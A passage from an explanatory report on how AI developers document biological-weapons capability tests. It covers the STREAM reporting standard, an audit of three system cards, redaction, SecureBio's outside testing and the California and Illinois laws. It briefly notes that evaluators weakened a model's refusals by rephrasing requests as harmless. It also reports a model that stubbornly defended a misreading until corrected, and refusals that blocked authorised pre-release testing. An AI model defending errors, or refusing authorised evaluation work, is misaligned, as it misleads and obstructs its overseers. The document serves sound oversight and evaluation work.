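| Model performance | 3 | Average or highest scores, with margins of error |
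| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human experts were, how long they had and how they scored |
| Results interpretation | 5 | How the results led to the conclusion, and what would have changed it |

A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it satisfies all the criteria. This is too strict, because some omissions matter much more than others. A reader can check the conclusion without knowing how the testers recruited their human experts, but not without knowing why the developer thinks the model falls short of a threshold.

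The interpretation criteria matter most in the dispute over biological weapons. They would have required OpenAI to explain how much each piece of evidence contributed to the o3 card's conclusion, an explanation that Stein-Perlman found missing. In a sample answer, McCaslin and colleagues rank a study of novices as the primary evidence and the WMDP questions as supporting evidence.

A developer should also state which results would have overturned its conclusion. For full marks, it must say whether it recorded these criteria in advance, publicly or with a credible outside body. In the sample answer, an imaginary company has told British and American government institutes that it would raise its risk rating if at least three of five conditions held. One of the conditions is an uplift of at least 30 percentage points for novices.

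The remaining interpretation criteria cover how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, whether its members disagreed, and how much the model's performance might improve within three to six months as people find better ways to use it. In the sample answer on disagreement, three of eight team members dispute the risk rating, and an outside panel supports it by two votes to one. A government official who read this would know that the rating was a close call, which they could not learn from the scores alone.

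Forecasts can be badly wrong. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a study in which AI models turned out to have already passed capability levels that experts had not expected until after 2030. This is a reason for developers to publish their forecasts, so that readers can find out how reliable they are.

The first version of STREAM covers only benchmark tests, with preliminary guidance in an appendix on trials with people, which give the best evidence about novices. Its criteria also apply only to the reporting, so a developer could get a full score for an honest account of poor tests and a conclusion that doesn't follow from them, though readers would be able to see the problem.

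### How three reports compared with the standard

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti marked the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. For most of the tests, two of them marked the report separately, and all three then met to settle disagreements. They sent their marks to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising the marks.

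Some STREAM criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so the audit counted 23 rather than 28. Eight of the 23 were fully satisfied by at least one report, another eight were partly satisfied by at least one, and the other seven were not met by any.

These totals combine the best parts of all three reports, and no single report did as well. OpenAI's report at least partly satisfied 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its ProtocolQA test, but only 8 of the 22 that applied to its long-form questions about biological threats. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

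OpenAI and Anthropic could improve their reporting of the virology test by adding labelled confidence intervals, as Google did. Google could add human scores, which the other two companies gave.

Reed and colleagues single out three of the criteria that no report met: example questions, full details of elicitation, and specific conditions that would falsify the conclusion. Readers most need example questions when a test is private. Anthropic described one private test as 33 questions about biological weapons and "specific steps of the weaponization pathway". Readers can't tell from this description whether the model had to recall facts or make a plan.

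The more serious omission is the falsification conditions, meaning the results that would overturn the conclusion. Without them, a developer could reach the same conclusion whatever the tests showed. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how the results would combine to change its overall judgement. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to weigh all the evidence together instead of following a fixed rule. They suggest that a developer could still publish in advance a set of results that would indicate higher risk, and revise it if new information emerged.

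All three auditors had helped write STREAM, and only one of them made the initial assessment of the Gemini report. The reports were published before STREAM existed, so the marks don't show how well the companies would do if they tried to meet it.

Nobody appears to have published a similar audit of the 2026 cards, and no developer appears to have announced that it follows STREAM. GovAI, where Reed and Righetti work, lists the standard among its proposals for 2025 but names no company that has adopted it. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview fits that impression because it gives a benchmark for each test, but to check its conclusion, readers would still need to know which combination of results would have changed it.

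### Rewriting a reassuring conclusion

Suppose a developer writes, "Our model does not provide meaningful uplift to novices, and significant barriers remain." Readers can't check either claim. If the developer had run a large enough trial, it could have written something like this invented example:

> We judge that this model is below our threshold for helping novices. We gave 600 science undergraduates with no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a harmless laboratory exercise. Of the 300 who could use the internet and a version of the model without safeguards, 96 finished (32%). Of the 300 who had only the internet, 90 finished (30%). The difference is 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 points worse to 9 points better. Before the trial, we told a government institute that we would treat the model as past the threshold unless we could rule out a gain of 10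 points. The model outscores most virologists on a written test, so that test is not reassuring. One of our five reviewers disagreed with our conclusion because an attacker could take longer than eight weeks. We will review the conclusion within six months, or sooner if a new version gives more accurate laboratory advice.

Readers can now check the arithmetic. With the same success rates but only 100 people in each group, the interval would have reached about 15 points, and the developer's own rule would have required treating the model as past the threshold.

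Readers can also dispute the threshold. GovAI's annual report summarises Righetti's estimate for a case in which AI raised the share of science graduates able to make a complex pathogen by ten percentage points and also helped them plan attacks. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which he equated to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. Six experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed his work gave similar median estimates, though all the forecasts were highly uncertain.

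On those figures, a ten-point threshold looks far too high, and the 30 points in STREAM's sample answer even more so. The developer could reply that finishing a harmless exercise is much easier than making a dangerous pathogen, so a ten-point gain on the exercise would mean a smaller gain on the real task. Critics and developers could usefully debate this only if the developer published its threshold.

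### Does detail help attackers?

Publishing some details would help attackers. McCaslin and colleagues cite little-known facts about particular pathogens and detailed information about how to acquire a weapon or complete a critical part of an attack. A list of the steps where a model helps most could also be dangerous, because it would give attackers ideas about what to ask the model.

Developers might also worry that publishing more detail would draw attackers' attention to the idea of using AI to make biological weapons. That worry was more persuasive before OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had met thresholds for helping people make known weapons. Details about sample sizes are unlikely to attract anyone the announcements didn't already attract.

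Most of what critics have asked for is not sensitive:

| Detail | Could it help an attacker? | How a developer could report it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions, human scores and margins of error | No | In full |
| Results that would change the conclusion | Rarely | In full, with general names for any sensitive tasks |
| An example question | Sometimes | With the pathogen and the method removed |
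| Ways around the safeguards | Yes | Effort spent on finding them; the methods go only to an outside body |
| Steps on which the model helps most | Yes | Only to an outside body, which publishes a statement |

A redacted question can still be informative. In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues give a sample question with the pathogen and the steps of the procedure removed. The redacted version still shows the type of task, the approximate length of the missing passages and how difficult the question is relative to the rest of the test, so a reader can see that the test requires a long technical plan rather than a quick fact.

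Some details are too dangerous to publish even in part. STREAM lets a developer share these with an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, which then publishes a statement about them, called an attestation. The developer loses no marks for leaving the details out of its report.

An outside body's attestation is more useful when it states what the body examined and what it concluded. Readers would learn much more from "The institute spent two weeks examining all 12 scenarios and agrees that the model is below the threshold" than from "The institute reviewed our methods." The American and British institutes had early access to o3, but this gave readers no extra reason for confidence because OpenAI's card contained none of the institutes' findings.

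Even with a detailed attestation, readers have to trust the institute, and other researchers can't look for mistakes it missed. Developers should therefore use attestations only for the sensitive parts of a report. Reed and colleagues note that developers may also keep elicitation methods private because the methods are commercially valuable. That may be legitimate, but readers should be able to tell whether methods were withheld for commercial or safety reasons.

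### What an outside assessment adds

An outside evaluator can also publish its own report, as SecureBio did for GPT-5.5. Besides test scores, the report drew on about 22 hours of open-ended conversations between two pre-release versions of the model and three SecureBio scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience.

They asked one version to propose experiments for a research project with unpublished results. Its suggestions largely matched what the researchers had done. It also misread some published papers, and in one case it kept defending its error until someone pointed it out. Readers could not have learned either fact from a score on a fixed set of questions.

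SecureBio thought the refusals it saw probably limited how much the models would help novices. But it thought the models might still help experienced people with planning, which OpenAI's High threshold doesn't cover.

SecureBio also showed how to report a safety failure without repeating the dangerous content. It quoted a response in which the model declined to recommend tools for a harmful purpose and then named several suitable ones. SecureBio replaced the purpose and the tools with general descriptions in brackets.

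SecureBio had access to the models for only about a week, from 2 to 9 April 2026. Even with OpenAI's filters off, the models refused many requests, so two of the three scientists struggled to establish how much the models knew about the scientists' specialities. Refusals also left too few results on some protein-design tasks to support firm conclusions.

SecureBio did not systematically try to get around the refusals, although its scientists sometimes weakened them by making a request sound harmless. Its judgement about novices has some of the same weaknesses as the developers' own conclusions, because no novices took part and a determined user might get past the refusals. SecureBio acknowledged not knowing how well the safeguards would hold up. It could have found out more with a helpful-only version of the model and a few more weeks, but an outside evaluator depends on the developer for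 access before release.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish some of this information. The requirement applies to companies that train the most computationally demanding models and have annual revenues above $500 million, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). When such a company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved, which it can do in a system card.

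The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One way is by giving "expert-level assistance" with making or releasing a biological weapon. The definition excludes information that the public can get in a similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind, so California's baseline is what people could find without such models.

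The law doesn't explicitly require developers to report human scores, margins of error or which results would change a conclusion. It encourages but doesn't require them to follow the industry's best practices. Developers may remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must generally describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

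SB 53 also forbids a developer to make "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a developer claims "no meaningful uplift" after a trial that was too small to detect a doubling of novices' success rate. Critics could call the claim misleading, but it would be hard to show that it was unreasonable, because "meaningful" has no agreed meaning. A claim to have ruled out a gain of ten percentage points would be much easier to test.

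Lawmakers weakened the bill before it passed. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, they added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The new maximum is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that qualifies as a large developer.

*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a page on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. This is plausible for interviews and blog posts. A large developer has to summarise its assessments and their results in a system card, so it can't stay silent there, but it could make the summary vaguer.

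Requiring large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish could do more to make them explain themselves. McCaslin and colleagues quote OpenAI promising in 2025 that the information it published would include "our reasoning for the deployment decision". If a company made such a promise in its framework and then released a card that, like o3's, lacked this reasoning, regulators could ask whether it had broken the law. A company could avoid this by promising less, but it would have to publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days.

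In Europe, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also includes testing for dangerous capabilities, according to McCaslin and colleagues.

In July 2026, Illinois enacted a law similar to California's. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* uses the same thresholds of harm and the same wording about expert-level assistance, but it also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. Neither California nor New York, which has its own law on large AI developers, requires this, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

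The auditors must have expertise in the safety of the most advanced models and no financial conflicts of interest, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Developers must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted audit report. Qualified auditors may be hard to find. An early version of California's bill also required annual audits, but only from 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Lawmakers later dropped the requirement.

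Auditors under the Illinois law will check compliance with its requirements for safety frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A developer might pass by running every test it had promised, even if its conclusion about biological weapons did not follow from the results. But an auditor who could see internal records could check some things that readers of a system card can't, such as whether the developer set its thresholds before it saw the scores.
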